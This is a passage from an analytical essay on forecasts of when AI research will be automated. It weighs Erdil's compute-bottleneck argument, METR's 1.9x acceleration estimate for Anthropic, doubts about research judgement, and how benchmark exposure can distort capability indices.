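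Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long argued for slower timelines, expects a much longer wait. In a debate of 27 November 2026, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Full automation is a broader milestone than automated AI research, so this date is not directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's. One reason for Erdil's view, given in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, is that new methods must be tested in experiments, which need computing power that extra AI researchers cannot supply. Another is that models still lack abilities that many jobs require.

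The formula used earlier for software releases shows how much computing limits could matter. If 40% of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 2.2 times as fast. Even if everything else took no time, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast. METR's estimate of Anthropic's current acceleration, 1.9 times, is below both figures, so it does not refute Erdil's argument.

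The strongest answer to Erdil is that the 40% need not stay fixed. Researchers with better judgement run fewer useless experiments and learn more from small ones, so they can get more from the same computing power. Lifland and colleagues try to model this by extrapolating research taste directly. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, though the public report omits the evidence. The most important disagreement between the two sides is probably whether models can acquire that judgement quickly.

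A third group doubts that existing tests help much in predicting when AI research will be automated. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks, and thinks researchers need to do much more work to understand such abilities. Developers can easily train models on coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. Training a model to choose a research direction is harder, because the result may take months to appear and may never be clear. A private bug-fixing test removes prior exposure to the code, but a program can still check the answers, so the test doesn't address this objection.

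However, AI that lacks good judgement can still speed up research a great deal, as long as people supply that judgement. OpenAI's researchers still set priorities and decide which results to pursue, and the company believes agents are meaningfully accelerating their work. The objection is therefore much stronger against forecasts of AI replacing researchers than against forecasts of AI helping them. METR (2026) makes a similar distinction in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2. It considered the model a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

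### When research speed is better evidence

Direct estimates of research speed have already replaced coding scores in many forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many people revising their timelines in response to METR's report on Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

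A measure of research speed should outweigh a coding score if it covers research as a whole. The rate at which new models improve meets this condition because it already reflects poor choices of experiment, shortages of computing power and time spent on review. Counts of lines of code or experiments are too narrow, since a laboratory can double both and learn little more. METR's estimate is better evidence on whether AI has sped up research at Anthropic than any resolve rate on startup code.

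The measure must also be tracked for long enough to distinguish a change in speed from one unusually good model. METR found that Anthropic's index had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. The difference between those rates amounts to only 3.5 points over three months, but 14 over a year, which is much harder to attribute to a single release. Tests on unseen code can give an earlier signal, because an evaluator can run them before a laboratory's staff have used the model. They are also better evidence about laboratories that publish nothing reliable about their pace of research.

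How far outsiders can check the estimate also matters. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to combine it. OpenAI publishes more. The November instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how staff use agents and spend their time, as well as experiments and OpenAI's own capability index.

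Exposure can also distort an index of capability. The speed-up of 1.9 would be unaffected if public benchmarks had always inflated Anthropic's scores by the same number of points, but if the inflation has grown since October 2025, some of the apparent acceleration is false. If growing exposure contributed 4 of the 29 points a year, for example, the speed-up would fall to 1.7, and the part due to AI, using METR's 80%, would fall to about 1.5. A laboratory could rule this out by recalculating the index with only unreleased tasks that its developers have never used for tuning.
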